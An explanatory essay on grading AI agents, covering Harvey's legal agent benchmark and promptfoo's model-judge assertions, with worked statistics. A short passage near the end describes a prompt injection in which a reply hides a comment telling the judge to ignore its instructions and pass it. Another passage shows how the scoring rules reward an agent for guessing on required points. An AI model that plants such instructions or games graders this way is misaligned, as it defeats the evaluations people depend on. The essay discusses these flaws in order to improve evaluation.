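*Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Each task begins with an instruction of about 50 words, written the way a partner might brief a junior lawyer. The agent also receives a folder of the client's papers, some of them irrelevant. It has to produce a finished document, such as a memo, which a model judge grades against a list of yes-or-no criteria.

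One task concerns the fictional $458 million sale of Crestview Software Solutions. Some of the company's contracts have change-of-control clauses, which alter the terms or give the other party new rights if Crestview gets a new owner. The agent has to find these clauses in a set of files that includes eight important contracts, assess the risk to the deal, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board.

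Harvey planted nine legal issues in the files. Each issue has four to nine of the 57 criteria, which cover the facts, the seriousness of the issue, the money at stake and the recommended action. One criterion is whether the memo says that an exclusive licence would become non-exclusive after the sale. A harder one is whether it gives the total financial exposure across all the contracts.

The memo passes only if it meets all 57 criteria, a rule that Harvey calls all-pass grading. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful", because a missed risk could change the terms of the deal or be discovered only after the deal closes. This argument is convincing for missed risks, because a memo that leaves one out reads as though the risk did not exist and can mislead the board as much as a false statement would.

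The argument is weaker for the rest of the rubric. Some criteria concern formatting, and a partner can fix a badly laid-out table in minutes. Partners also expect to correct drafts, and a memo with one gap may still save them hours of work. LawNext, a news site about legal technology, points out that Harvey's team defined good legal work in consultation with its research collaborators. Lawyers who buy Harvey's products might define it differently.

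### Most criteria met, few tasks passed

The criterion pass rate is the share of all criteria that a model's documents meet. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which a document meets every criterion. The two rates can be very different for the same work. The table shows results from Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), published in July, and from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), published in November. Both companies used 120 private tasks that Harvey supplied, and neither cancelled scores for false statements.

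| Model | Tester | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Artificial Analysis | 90.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Artificial Analysis | 91.1% | 7.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis | 93.6% | 14.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Vals AI | 94.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vals AI | 96.3% | 27.1% |

Much of the difference arises because a model must meet every criterion to pass a task. If a model had a 94% chance of meeting each of the 57 criteria, and the criteria were independent, it would meet them all with probability 0.94^57, or about 3%. The models in the table do better than this. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of criteria, so it should pass about 4% of tasks with 57 criteria, but it passed 16.3%. Shorter rubrics can't explain this, because even the shortest, with 44 criteria, would give only 9%.

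The failures must therefore cluster, with several missed criteria in some documents and none in others. This happens partly because an agent that overlooks a legal issue usually fails all the criteria about it. If the agent had a 94% chance of handling each of Crestview's nine issues perfectly, and otherwise missed the issue completely, the memo would pass 57% of the time (0.94^9). Real all-pass rates lie between these two extremes. Some tasks are also harder than others, which concentrates the failures further.

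### Adding a gate for false statements

All-pass grading misses errors that no criterion covers, a problem Farrow and colleagues also found in HealthBench's rubrics. A memo that met all 57 criteria would pass even if it included an invented termination fee, as long as no criterion mentioned that fee. An invented fee in a formal memo to the board would be a confident error.

Harvey's earlier benchmark, BigLaw Bench, subtracted points for invented content. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well BigLaw Bench's rubrics measured quality. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three intended levels of quality for 30 of the tasks, and practising lawyers graded documents against the rubrics and compared them in pairs. The paired comparisons ranked the documents much closer to the intended order than the rubric scores did, averaging 0.908 against 0.150 on a scale where 1 is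 an exact match and 0 is no relation.

The researchers produced the quality levels by changing the prompt, so the intended order is an imperfect standard. Still, the lawyers evidently noticed differences between the documents that the rubric scores mostly didn't reflect.

False statements may be one such difference. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* cites studies by Harvey in which experts named hallucinations as a main factor in choosing between two otherwise thorough documents. That finding is Harvey's own, but it is plausible, and it led the two companies to build version 1.1 together. The new version grades each document in two ways:

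- Three model judges check the document against every criterion. The task's score is the share of judges who find all the criteria met, so it can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.
- A separate checker lists statements that appear to be false, with quotations as evidence. In a second step, it re-examines each one against the client's papers and upholds or dismisses it. An error is material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and otherwise minor. One material error sets the task's score to 0, while minor errors don't affect it.

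Averaging the scores over all the tasks gives the gated all-pass rate. Here is how the rules would treat several versions of the Crestview memo:

| Memo | Score |
|---|---|
| Meets all 57 criteria, with no false statements | 1 |
| The same, but one judge considers a criterion unmet | 2/3 |
| Meets all 57 criteria, with one minor error | 1 |
| Meets all 57 criteria, but invents a termination fee | 0 |
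| Meets 56 criteria, with no false statements | 0 |
| The agent abandons the task and explains why | 0 |

An agent that admits it can't do the task gets the same score as one that misleads the board. The rules can also encourage guessing within a document. Suppose a memo is otherwise perfect, but the agent is only 20% sure of its figure for total financial exposure, which a criterion requires. Leaving out the figure guarantees a score of 0, while guessing gives an expected score of 0.2. The confidence threshold for including a required statement is therefore zero, as under binary grading.

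The incentive is the opposite for a statement that no criterion requires. Including it can't raise the score and may reduce the score to zero if the statement is wrong, so the agent does best to leave it out unless certain that it is correct. The agent doesn't see the rubric, so it has to judge what a partner would consider essential. An agent that tried to maximise its score would guess about the central points and say as little as possible about everything else, which is not what a client would want.

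The gate is also narrow. It covers statements that contradict the client's papers, attribute to a paper something it doesn't contain, or make specific claims about the case with no basis in the file. It doesn't cover errors about the law, so a memo that cites a non-existent court case could pass unless a criterion happened to catch the error. This is a serious gap. Magesh, Surani and colleagues point out in *Legal RAG Hallucinations* that LexisNexis was already promising "hallucination-free" legal citations in 2023, which suggests that its customers worried a lot about false ones.

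### More criteria met, but more false statements

The gate can change which model looks best. These results are from early December 2026, for models at their highest reasoning setting, and come from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*:

| Model | Criterion pass rate | Material errors per task | Gated all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
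| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Someone choosing among the top 15 entries in the ranking by criterion pass rate alone would pick Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which also made the most material errors (serious false statements). Its rate amounts to about 200 material errors over 120 tasks, 28 times as many as GPT-6.2 Astra, which made about 7. If the errors fell at random, about 19% of Muse Spark's documents would have none, compared with 94% of GPT-6.2 Astra's.

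The difference in gated all-pass rates is less decisive, because 120 tasks is a small sample. If each task is a simple pass or fail, the standard error (the typical size of a chance variation) is 3.3 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.6 for Muse Spark, and √(3.3² + 2.6²), or about 4.2, for the difference between them. The gap of 6.1 points is about 1.5 times that. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in seven. The error counts are much stronger evidence that the models differ, because a document with one material error affects the gated rate the same way as a document with ten.

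In Vals AI's results, which don't use the gate, Muse Wonder Full passed 23.3% of the tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16.3%. In Artificial Analysis's gated ranking, GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead. The gate may have reversed their order, but the two testers also used different judges and software, and Vals AI warns against comparing the two sets of results.

### Who decides what is material?

A model, not a lawyer, decides whether an error is material. Suppose a memo says that ending a contract requires 60 days' notice when it requires 90. The error is material if the buyer plans to end the contract soon after the sale, and may be minor if nobody intends to end it. Two lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it is material. On the MQM scale for translations, such a disagreement changes the size of the deduction, but here it can change the whole task's score from 1 to 0.

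The checker, GPT-6 Sol, is an OpenAI model. It found between 0.03 and 0.09 material errors per task in OpenAI's eight entries in the top 15, and between 0.36 and 1.68 in the seven from other companies. OpenAI's models may really make fewer errors, but GPT-6 Sol could also miss a closely related model's error because it misreads the contract in the same way.

Artificial Analysis tested for bias towards their own companies' models in the three judges that apply the rubric, and found very little. Its methodology includes no such result for the checker, where bias would matter more because one model decides instead of three. Running the check again with models from two other companies would show how much of the gap depends on the choice of checker.

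### False alarms and faulty criteria

A long document gives the checker many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a memo contains 200 true statements about the client's papers, and the checker wrongly classifies one true statement in 1,000 as a material error. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^200, so about 18% of flawless memos would score 0. If the web-search method that Farrow and colleagues tried on medical answers had been used to cancel scores, it would have cancelled those of more than half of the unaltered answers.

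Artificial Analysis designed the checker's second step to prevent false alarms and made it fairly conservative, which probably means some real errors get through. In its methodology, Artificial Analysis describes GPT-6 Sol as effective at finding material errors but gives no rate for false alarms or missed errors. Without those rates, a reader can't tell how much of a low score is due to the checker's mistakes.

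The gate also ignores length, so one material error cancels the score whether the agent wrote a two-page memo or a fifty-page report. In an earlier test of hallucinations, Harvey reported the error rate alongside the total number of sentences, so readers could see whether a system made more errors because it wrote more. Ignoring length is reasonable if a client would rely on every page, but it favours agents that write less.

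All-pass grading is just as sensitive to faults in the rubric. Vals AI reports that Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private tasks because no agent could meet them. Each task has about 55 criteria, so these 17 made up around 0.3% of the total and barely affected the criterion pass rate. But each one made its task impossible to pass. If they were in 17 different tasks, a perfect agent could have passed at most 103 of the 120 tasks, or 86%.

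The judges have to be extremely accurate too. A judge that wrongly rejected one in every 200 criteria that a memo met would fail about 25% of perfect memos with 57 criteria. Averaging three judges' scores reduces the effect of such mistakes, because a perfect memo that only one judge fails keeps two-thirds of its score.

### Measuring progress with near-passes

An all-pass rate is a poor guide to progress among weaker models. In the July results from Artificial Analysis, 13 of the 28 models did not fully pass any task. Such a model could meet twice as many criteria and still score zero.

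*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) bases a large claim on few passes, even among the stronger models. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 passed 2.1%. The researchers divided the areas of law into three groups, found a different leader in each, and concluded that the best systems for law firms would combine several models.

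GPT-5.5 led one of the groups. If the set had 120 tasks, as the later versions do, GPT-5.5 passed only two or three overall, so that lead depends on three tasks at most. The conclusion that law firms need several models may be right, but it also suits Harvey, because it gives firms a reason to buy access through an intermediary like Harvey.

Artificial Analysis restores some of the lost information with a near-pass rate, which also counts documents that miss one criterion, or up to two. It uses a number rather than a percentage because rubrics range from 44 to 90 criteria, and a 5% allowance would forgive two misses in a short rubric and four in a long one. This table shows what to expect with 57 independent criteria:

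| Chance of meeting each criterion | No misses | At most one | At most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 2% | 7% |
| 94% | 3% | 14% | 33% |
| 96% | 10% | 33% | 60% |
| 98% | 32% | 68% | 89% |

When a model goes from meeting 90% of the criteria to meeting 94%, its all-pass rate rises by only about three points, but its near-pass rate, the share of tasks with at most two misses, rises by 26 points. The near-pass rate therefore shows progress earlier, and the change is easier to detect in a sample of 120 tasks. It doesn't help with a model that meets 80% of the criteria, for which the criterion pass rate is still the better measure.

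The near-pass rate treats every criterion alike, so a document can be a near-pass despite a serious omission. A memo that misses one formatting requirement and a memo that omits the total financial exposure both count as one miss. Marking the criteria that a partner would refuse to overlook, as FrontierCode does with its blockers, would separate these cases, though someone would have to choose those criteria. The near-pass rate also keeps the rule that a document with a material error scores zero, however few criteria it misses.

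Harvey does give credit for partial work when it trains a model. It used reinforcement learning to adapt Kimi K3, an open-weight model, for legal tasks. The reward combined the fraction of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, plus a bonus for a perfect score. Partial credit helps because training compared eight attempts at the same task. If each attempt had a 10% chance of passing, all eight would fail on 43% of tasks. An all-pass reward would give every attempt at those tasks a zero, and the model would learn nothing from them.

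Harvey reports that this training raised the model's all-pass rate by nine percentage points, almost doubling it. Harvey ran its own test of the trained model but took the original model's score from Vals AI, so some of the gain may come from differences between the two test set-ups. Neither score includes the gate. The reward Harvey describes also has no separate penalty for false statements, so a model trained this way would lose no reward for inventing a termination fee unless a criterion covered it.

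## Promptfoo's llm-rubric: a model's judgement as an assertion

Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing applications built on language models, lets developers use a model judge on their own products, much as Harvey's benchmark does on tasks that Harvey wrote. In its llm-rubric assertion, the developer writes a criterion in plain words, and the test passes if a model judge decides that the reply meets it. The judge can handle varied wording, which a keyword test can't, but it can also accept a false answer.

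### A configuration, step by step

This promptfoo file asks the earlier question about Australia's capital:

```yaml
prompts:
  - '{{question}}'
providers:
  - openai:gpt-5-mini
defaultTest:
  options:
    provider: openai:gpt-6-sol
tests:
  - vars:
      question: What is the capital of Australia?
    assert:
      - type: llm-rubric
        value: |
          The question was: {{question}}
          The reply names Canberra and says nothing false.
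        threshold: 0.8
```

When the developer runs it:

1. promptfoo puts the question into the prompt and sends it to GPT-5 mini, the model under test;
2. promptfoo sends the reply and the criterion (the text under `value`) to the judge, GPT-6 Sol;
3. the judge returns a written reason, a score from 0 to 1 and a pass value, which is true or false;
4. promptfoo applies the threshold and records a pass or a fail.

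For the reply "The capital is Sydney. Canberra is only the seat of the High Court", which fooled the keyword test, the judge might return:

```json
{"reason": "Names Sydney as the capital.", "score": 0.1, "pass": false}
```

The criterion repeats the question because the judge's standard prompt has placeholders only for the reply and the criterion, according to Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics*. Without the question, the judge would have to guess what the reply was answering.

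The score and the pass value can disagree. Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric* gives the rules for deciding the result:

| The judge returns | No threshold | Threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| pass: true, score: 0.9 | pass | pass |
| pass: true, score: 0 | pass | fail |
| pass: false, score: 0.9 | fail | fail |
| score: 0.1, no pass value | pass | fail |
| neither | fail | fail |

The fourth row shows a common mistake. If a developer asks the judge for a score with partial credit but forgets to set the threshold, the test passes any reply that scores above zero. The false answer about Sydney would pass with its score of 0.1.

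DeepEval, another open-source framework, relies on the score alone. Most of its metrics return a number from 0 to 1, and the test passes if the number reaches a threshold, 0.5 by default. Some of promptfoo's own metrics also default to 0.5, including one that checks whether a source supports the reply. Braintrust's *Configure scorer pass threshold via API* describes a similar setting in a commercial tool. A default of 0.5 is low for factual work, because if a metric measures the share of claims that the source supports, a reply with half its claims unsupported would pass.

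The wording of the criterion matters as much as the threshold. A stock example in promptfoo's documentation is "Is not apologetic and provides a clear, concise answer". The wrong answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" meets that criterion, but "Sorry, I don't know" does not. Another example, which uses the inverted assertion `not-llm-rubric`, fails a reply that "apologizes or hedges before answering". These examples illustrate the syntax, but a developer who copied them would be testing for confidence, not truth. By contrast, another example in the documentation asks a model without live data about the weather in New York, and the reply passes only if the model says it is uncertain or unable to answer.

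### What the judge has to go on

A judge that receives only a reply has to rely on what it learned in training. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how much this matters by giving judges the same texts with and without the source material. In one case, someone wanted to know what it usually costs to build another storey onto a home. The system found three passages and replied that none of them gave the answer, although the first put the price at $100 to $300 per square foot. An unnecessary abstention like this reads just like a justified one, and a judge that received only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also received the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave the price range.

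The researchers compared three judges, the most expensive costing at least ten times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it passes. Random guessing would score 0.5. On one collection of claims, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so having the source mattered far more than which judge was used.

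Developers don't need to supply a whole document. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors that it found with all of it. Most of the researchers' numerical predictions failed, including many they had derived from a theory of control systems, but these measurements don't depend on the theory.

Feedback from a poorly informed judge can also make a system worse, which matters if a developer feeds the judge's `reason` back to the model. When a model revised its text using comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions, the share of instructions it followed fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise, with no comments, raised the share to 87%.

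When a question has a definite answer, the developer can put that answer in the criterion, as the configuration above does. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Experts marked 1,200 replies from six models as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the same replies, and the researchers separated the questions each judge had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong.

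The figures below are for judging one reply at a time, as llm-rubric does. They show agreement with the experts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Its own answer had been | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
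| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, the judges were little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Confident errors are most likely to get through on these questions, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer will accept it. An expert's reference answer removed most of the problem, and the small Qwen model did better with one than GPT-4o did without one. The models are old and the samples small, so the exact figures won't hold for current judges. Stronger judges can answer more questions, but developers also test models on harder ones.

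The reference answer has to be correct. The older benchmark came with answers written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or had faulty reasoning. When they deliberately gave the judges a slightly wrong reference, the judges agreed with the experts less than they had with no reference.

A judge may also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes tests in which researchers replaced the correct reference answer with a different one, and the judges often still graded by what they had learned in training. This can be useful when the reference is faulty, and Krumdick and colleagues saw judges grade replies correctly in such cases. But it's a problem when the facts have changed since the judge's training. A reply that correctly names a new head of government may fail because the judge's training data named the old one.

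A reference answer can mislead a judge when a question has many acceptable answers. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on news summaries, giving the judge the original article raised its precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A judge with both texts may mark a true statement as an error because the reference summary leaves it out.

### Confident wording and invented citations

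Even with the right answer in front of it, a judge may react to how a reply is worded. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with 2,000 answers to factual questions. The researchers produced each answer in a plain version, an assured version with phrases such as "I am confident that", and a hedged version with phrases such as "I'm not sure". The facts stayed the same, and the judges had a reference answer. Here is how often GPT-4o accepted answers that GPT-4 had written:

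| | Plain | Assured | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

Hedging reduced this judge's acceptance of correct answers far more than its acceptance of wrong ones. The judge accepted assured answers no more often than plain ones. The typical confident error is a plain false sentence, so it already has the style that this judge accepted most often. People who marked a sample of the answers were about equally accurate whether the wording was hedged, plain or assured.

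The effect varied widely between judges. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of the plain correct answers and 47.8% of the hedged ones, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted a slightly higher share of the hedged answers than of the plain ones. Some hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", were strong enough that a judge could reasonably count the answer as an abstention.

Newer judges handle tone much better. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, asked three models to pick the better of two answers to each of 500 questions. In one test, the wrong answer was assertive and the right answer hedged. In another, the wrong answer cited an invented study or institution and the right answer cited nothing. The last column shows results from the second test after the researchers warned the judge about such citations.

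| Judge | Right choice, assertive error | Right choice, invented citation | Invented citation, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

An assertive tone almost never misled Claude Opus 4.6, but an invented citation did about one time in five. Gemma did no better than chance. The task was easier than llm-rubric's because the judge saw the right answer beside the wrong one. The paper reports no results for plainly worded pairs, so the wording may not have caused all the mistakes.

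The warning may work less well in practice than in this test. Citations appeared only in wrong answers, so a judge that treated every citation as a sign of error would have scored perfectly. In a real product, some citations are genuine, and such a judge might fail good replies that contain them.

Yin and colleagues also had each judge review its first choice for bias. This helped less against invented citations. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes this way, compared with 62 when it had the warning in advance. In its review, it typically recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still concluded that its choice had been unbiased.

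How a developer prompts the judge can also change the effect of tone. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer more assertive shifted the results towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points under the ordinary prompt. The shift was at most 2 points under a second way of prompting and 8 to 14 points under a third. Tone may matter more when the criterion concerns a person or a style. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models scored job-interview answers and gave confident versions an average of 3.28, compared with 2.61 for hedged ones.

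Judges that can gather their own evidence can be misled too. In one test in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database, and two copies of a judge checked the database and confirmed that all 200 rows were there. One copy had also received a false note, presented as an expert's. It gave the agent 0.70 and failed the run, while the other copy gave 0.99.

A reply can contain instructions to the judge. Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge* gives the example of a hidden comment that tells the judge to ignore its instructions and return a pass. The guide recommends labelling the reply as untrusted text and checking it for such instructions first, but warns that labels alone won't stop a determined attacker.

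### Judges that share the model's mistakes

In Krumdick and colleagues' study, judges on average passed wrong answers more often when they had written them, a tendency researchers call self-preference. The difference was largest when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as the reference, and an expert's reference reduced it.

A developer can set up such a test in promptfoo by accident. If the configuration names the model under test in `defaultTest.provider` and doesn't name a judge, promptfoo also uses that model as the judge. If the configuration sets neither, promptfoo chooses a judge based on which companies' access keys are on the developer's computer, so two colleagues who run the same file may be using different judges.

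Promptfoo's guide advises choosing a different model as the judge, but this solves only part of the problem. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews later research that linked self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, as well as to which model wrote it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

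Shared mistakes limit what a developer gains by adding judges. Promptfoo can require two out of three judges to pass a reply, and the example in its guide uses three OpenAI models. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between judges' errors at about 0.7 for MiniMax models and above 0.94 for Qwen3 models. With a correlation of 0.7, the majority is right only about 80.5% of the time under the study's statistical model, half a percentage point more than a single judge.

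### Yes or no, or a score?

The judge in llm-rubric can return both a verdict and a score, and practitioners disagree about which to use. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, recommend yes/no verdicts. *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (hamel.dev, 2025) gives their reasons. On a 1-5 scale, raters disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, they choose middle scores to avoid the hard decisions that a yes/no question forces, and detecting an improvement takes a larger sample. Husain and Shankar also have a domain expert write notes alongside each verdict on what went wrong.

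*Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* takes a similar view, also because it is hard to get people and models to use a five-point scale consistently. For subjective qualities such as conciseness, it instead recommends comparing two outputs and allowing ties.

A score can show progress and severity that a yes/no verdict hides. Suppose a reply should contain five facts. If the old version of the product includes two of them and the new version includes four, a yes/no verdict on completeness is "no" both times. Promptfoo's guide recommends verdicts for deciding whether to release a new version and scores for following trends or finding borderline cases.

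In answer to the first point, Husain and Shankar suggest asking five yes/no questions, one per fact, and counting the yes answers. That count is itself a six-point scale, so the remaining disagreement is about whether a judge should choose a number in one step or make several simple decisions that ordinary code adds up. Counting doesn't account for severity unless somebody gives the questions different weights, as HealthBench's physicians did.

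Most of the evidence comes from companies' own tests, and it favours scales with few levels. sysdesign-wiki's *Binary vs. graded LLM scoring* quotes Instacart, a grocery-delivery company whose engineers found that yes/no verdicts on its support chatbot were more consistent than scores from 1 to 10 and closer to human judgement. Chavali's *Testing binary vs score evals on the latest models* reports tests from 2025 in which numeric scores bunched together, so texts with different numbers of errors often got similar marks. Yes/no verdicts and letter grades were more stable. Promptfoo's guide cites research by Databricks, a data company, that found two-point and three-point scales more consistent than finer ones.

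These results support using a small number of clearly defined levels, but they don't show that two is best. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that stronger judges were less sensitive to the number of levels, so the objection to fine scales may weaken as judges improve.

For confident errors, the choice of questions matters more than the number of levels. Two yes/no criteria are enough to recover SimpleQA's three grades:

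```yaml
assert:
  - type: llm-rubric
    metric: nothing_false
    value: Says nothing false. The capital is Canberra.
  - type: llm-rubric
    metric: answered
    value: Names a city as the capital of Australia.
```

| Reply | nothing_false | answered |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | pass | pass |
| "Sydney" | fail | pass |
| "I don't know" | pass | fail |

The whole test fails for both "Sydney" and "I don't know", but promptfoo records each named criterion separately. With criteria like these for each of the 100 questions, System A would pass `nothing_false` 60 times and `answered` 100 times, while System B would pass `nothing_false` 90 times and `answered` 65 times. A third criterion could check whether the reply expresses any doubt, to separate confident errors from hesitant ones.

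### Measuring the judge's mistakes

Before relying on a judge, a developer can compare its verdicts with a person's. Promptfoo's guide suggests using 30 to 50 labelled examples and rewording the criterion until the judge agrees with more than 90% of the labels. The developer then tests the judge on separate examples, because a criterion can end up fitting only the examples used to improve it. hamel.dev's *AI Evals* recommends more labels, 100 to 200 for each kind of failure. The final test set should include 30 to 50 good outputs and 30 to 50 bad ones where possible.

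As on HealthBench, a judge that passes everything can reach high overall agreement if most outputs are good. The developer therefore needs to measure sensitivity, the share of good outputs that the judge passes, separately from specificity, the share of bad outputs that it fails.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) has the necessary counts for a judge that graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
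|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers. It passed 85% of the answers that people marked right (its sensitivity, 61.2/72.0) and failed about 97% of those they marked wrong (its specificity, 27.1/28.0). When it failed a right answer, it was often because the answer was less specific than the official one. GPT-4o's accuracy was 62% according to the judge and 72% according to people. Both the judge and the human raters had the official answers, which probably explains why the judge passed so few wrong answers.

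The labelled bad outputs should resemble the errors the product makes. One example in promptfoo's guide is "Lyon is the capital of France", which any current judge would reject. A developer who writes 50 errors like that will measure a specificity close to 100%, but the judge will pass subtle errors much more often when it is used on the product.

### Correcting the pass rate

Once a developer knows the judge's two rates, a short formula corrects the observed pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take it from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Let:

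- g be the true share of good outputs;
- a be the judge's sensitivity;
- b be the judge's specificity;
- r be the observed pass rate.

The judge passes a share a of the good outputs and a share 1 − b of the bad ones, so:

r = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − b)

Collecting the terms with g gives r = g(a + b − 1) + (1 − b), and therefore:

g = (r + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 95% of good outputs and fails 70% of bad ones, and the observed pass rate is 70%. Then the true share of good outputs is g = (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40/0.65, or about 62%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 615 are good and 385 are bad. The judge passes about 585 of the good ones and 115 of the bad ones, so about one in six of its 700 passes is a bad output.

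A judge like this also makes real improvements look smaller. If the true share of good outputs rises by 10 points, the observed pass rate rises by 10 × (a + b − 1), which is 6.5 points here. If a + b equals 1, the judge passes good and bad outputs equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate.

The formula assumes that the two rates are the same for the outputs under test as for the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the new outputs contain a different proportion of good ones. It fails if the bad outputs are of a different kind, and Systems A and B show how. Suppose the judge passes 95% of right answers and 30% of false ones, and always fails "I don't know":

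| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of right answers | 60% | 55% |
| Observed pass rate | 69% | 55% |
| Corrected with A's rates | 60% | 39% |
| Corrected with each system's own rates | 60% | 55% |

The judge passes some false answers, and A gives four times as many false answers as B, so A's lead widens from 5 points to about 14. Correcting both systems' scores with the judge's rates on A's outputs makes the comparison even worse, because the judge's specificity is 70% on A's outputs but 93% on B's. It is higher on B's because most of B's failures are abstentions, which the judge never passes.

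*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of labels for several models without checking that the judge treats them alike. A developer can label outputs from each model separately, or measure the judge's rates separately for false answers and abstentions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a correction that allows the rates to differ between groups of outputs.

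### How many labels are enough?

The judge's rates are themselves estimates from a small sample, and this makes the corrected figure less certain. For n judged outputs, m₁ labelled good ones and m₀ labelled bad ones, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of g as:

[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − g)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + g² × a(1 − a)/m₁ ] / (a + b − 1)²

The three terms in the square brackets come from the judged outputs, the labelled bad outputs and the labelled good ones. The margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is 1.96 times the square root of the whole expression. The table shows this margin for the same product when about 62% of outputs are good and 1,000 are judged. The last row shows the margin without the judge, from counting the good outputs in a labelled random sample.

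| Judge (sensitivity, specificity) | Labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 70% | 30 good, 30 bad | ±13 points |
| 95%, 70% | 50 good, 50 bad | ±10 points |
| 95%, 70% | 200 good, 200 bad | ±6 points |
| 95%, 97% | 50 good, 50 bad | ±6 points |
| No judge | 100 at random | ±10 points |

With 50 labels of each kind, the true share could be anywhere from about 51% to 72%. Judging more outputs would barely help, since even an unlimited number would leave a margin of about 9 points. Raising the judge's specificity from 70% to 97% would help much more, nearly halving the margin. The easiest way to do that may be to put a source or reference in the criterion.

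For the weaker judge, the correction is no more precise than ignoring the judge and counting good outputs among 100 random ones. It also takes more labelling, because the developer would have to label about 130 random outputs to find 50 bad ones. The judge becomes worthwhile when the developer can reuse the labels for many later versions of the product, provided the judge's rates stay the same.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves more generally that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller. Developers who test the newest models often face this limit, because no stronger judge exists yet.

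Correction also applies only to the total. A developer can use it to estimate that about 115 of the 700 passes are bad outputs, but not to identify which ones, and promptfoo shows a pass for all 700.
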